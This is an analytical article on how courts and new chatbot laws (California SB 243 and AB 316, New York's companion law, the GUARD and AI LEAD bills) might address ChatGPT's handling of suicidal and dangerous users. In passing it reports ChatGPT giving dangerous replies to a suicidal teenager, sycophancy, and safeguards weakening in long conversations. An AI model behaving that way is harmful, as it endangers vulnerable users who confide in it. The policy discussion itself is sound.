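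If Canadian law applies, *Smith v. Jones* (1999) gives the province limited support. In that case, the Supreme Court of Canada allowed a psychiatrist to disclose confidential information about a dangerous man. The court considered whether there was a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, whether the harm would be serious, and whether the danger was imminent. It was deciding when disclosure is permitted, but the province needs a court to hold that OpenAI was required to disclose. The requirement of imminence also favours OpenAI. No ruling in the province's case is publicly known.

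### What the new chatbot laws require

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. ChatGPT very probably meets the definition because it has a memory and many people confide in it, though most use it for practical tasks.

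As signed in October 2025, the law imposes these main duties:

- The provider must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the protocol must include a referral to a crisis service.
- If the provider knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI and, during continuing use, give a reminder at least every three hours to take a break.
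- From July 2027 the provider must report each year how many crisis referrals it made and describe its protocols to California's Office of Suicide Prevention.

Anyone injured by a violation of the law can sue for an injunction and for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law took effect too late to apply to Adam Raine's case. It was in force when Mathias Habib died in April 2026, but his family could win a claim under it only if it applied to his account and they could connect a violation to his death.

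The Raine case also exposes a weakness in the law. ChatGPT repeatedly directed Adam to sources of help, so it would often have met the requirement to refer him to a crisis service. The duty to prevent harmful content is more relevant to the answers his parents complain about, but the law requires a provider to *maintain a protocol*, and OpenAI could argue that one dangerous reply doesn't prove it had none. The law doesn't directly address sycophancy or the weakening of safeguards in long conversations.

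A second California law, AB 316, may matter more in the private cases. It bars a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI can still dispute causation and fault on other grounds.

New York's companion law has been in force since November 2025. Its definition is narrower, covering only systems that remember the user, ask unprompted emotional questions and sustain a personal dialogue. Utah and Illinois regulate chatbots that provide or appear to provide therapy, so their laws probably don't cover ordinary use of ChatGPT. The table compares the main laws with two bills that US senators introduced in autumn 2025.

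| Law or bill | Covers ChatGPT? | If a user speaks of suicide | If a user threatens others | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243, in force | Very probably | Prevent harmful content; refer to a crisis service | No specific duty | Injured people |
| New York companion law, in force | Arguably | Make reasonable efforts to detect it; refer to a crisis service | No specific duty | The attorney general |
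| GUARD Act, federal bill | Yes | Bans knowingly or recklessly offering a chatbot that encourages it | The same ban covers encouraging imminent violence | Federal and state attorneys general |
| AI LEAD Act, federal bill | Yes | No specific duty; ordinary product liability | No specific duty; ordinary product liability | Attorneys general and injured people |

The GUARD Act would also require age checks and bar minors from AI companions. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products, which would settle one of the main disputes in the private lawsuits. Kansas Attorney General Kris Kobach complained in October 2026 that Congress had been deliberating about AI for more than a year while people were being harmed.

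None of these laws or bills requires a company to tell the police about a dangerous user, so OpenAI still largely sets its own threshold for referrals. Canada's privacy law permits a company to disclose personal information in an emergency that threatens someone's life, but doesn't require it. Two broader Canadian bills lapsed in January 2025. The Online Harms Act was aimed mainly at social media and would not clearly have covered private chatbot conversations. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems.

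### Lawsuits and regulation as ways to change ChatGPT

Kobach argues that suing is faster than legislating. An attorney general can use an existing consumer-protection law, while a new statute may take years to pass and then be challenged in court. Lawsuits can also uncover facts that legislators need. Nobody outside OpenAI knew enough in 2024 to write a sensible rule on sycophancy, and the company's internal messages and test results may show what such a rule should contain. The threat of a large verdict also gives OpenAI a reason to fix dangers that no statute covers.

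But a lawsuit changes one company at a time, and a user who finds ChatGPT too cautious can switch to another chatbot within a minute. That is a sound argument for industry-wide rules, though OpenAI has an obvious interest in making it. Parallel suits could also produce conflicting orders, with one state's court requiring ChatGPT to end conversations about suicide and another's requiring it to keep the person talking. And deception suits give companies a reason to say less about safety, since they can be sued over promises they break. The states' claims about failure to warn only partly offset this incentive.

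Legislators can consider people who never appear in court, including those who say a chatbot helped them stay alive, while a jury that hears about one death isn't asked to weigh how losing access to chatbots would affect everyone else. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill in October 2025 because he thought it could end up banning minors from using chatbots altogether.

The main danger of regulation is that companies will comply without making users safer. California will count crisis referrals, but the count could rise because ChatGPT is getting better at detecting people in danger, because more people are in danger, or because ChatGPT is giving hotline numbers to people who don't need them. A better report would include the share of suicidal messages that received a dangerous answer, as judged by outside clinicians reviewing a random sample.

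Regulation is the better tool for the review of flagged conversations. People normally can't sue until someone is hurt, so nobody could sue when a teenager's plan for a school shooting went unread until after the planned date. A regulator could require OpenAI to report how long it takes for a person to read its most serious flags, and could set a limit of, say, one hour. Lawsuits are more useful for now on the design of the model, because the evidence needed to write good rules is still mostly in OpenAI's files.

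Lawsuits and safety laws also reinforce each other. A plaintiff can cite the violation of a safety law as evidence of negligence, and SB 243 preserves companies' duties under other laws, so complying with it doesn't protect OpenAI from a family's suit. If the coordinated cases in San Francisco reveal which safeguards failed and what it would have cost to repair them, legislators could require those repairs for every chatbot.
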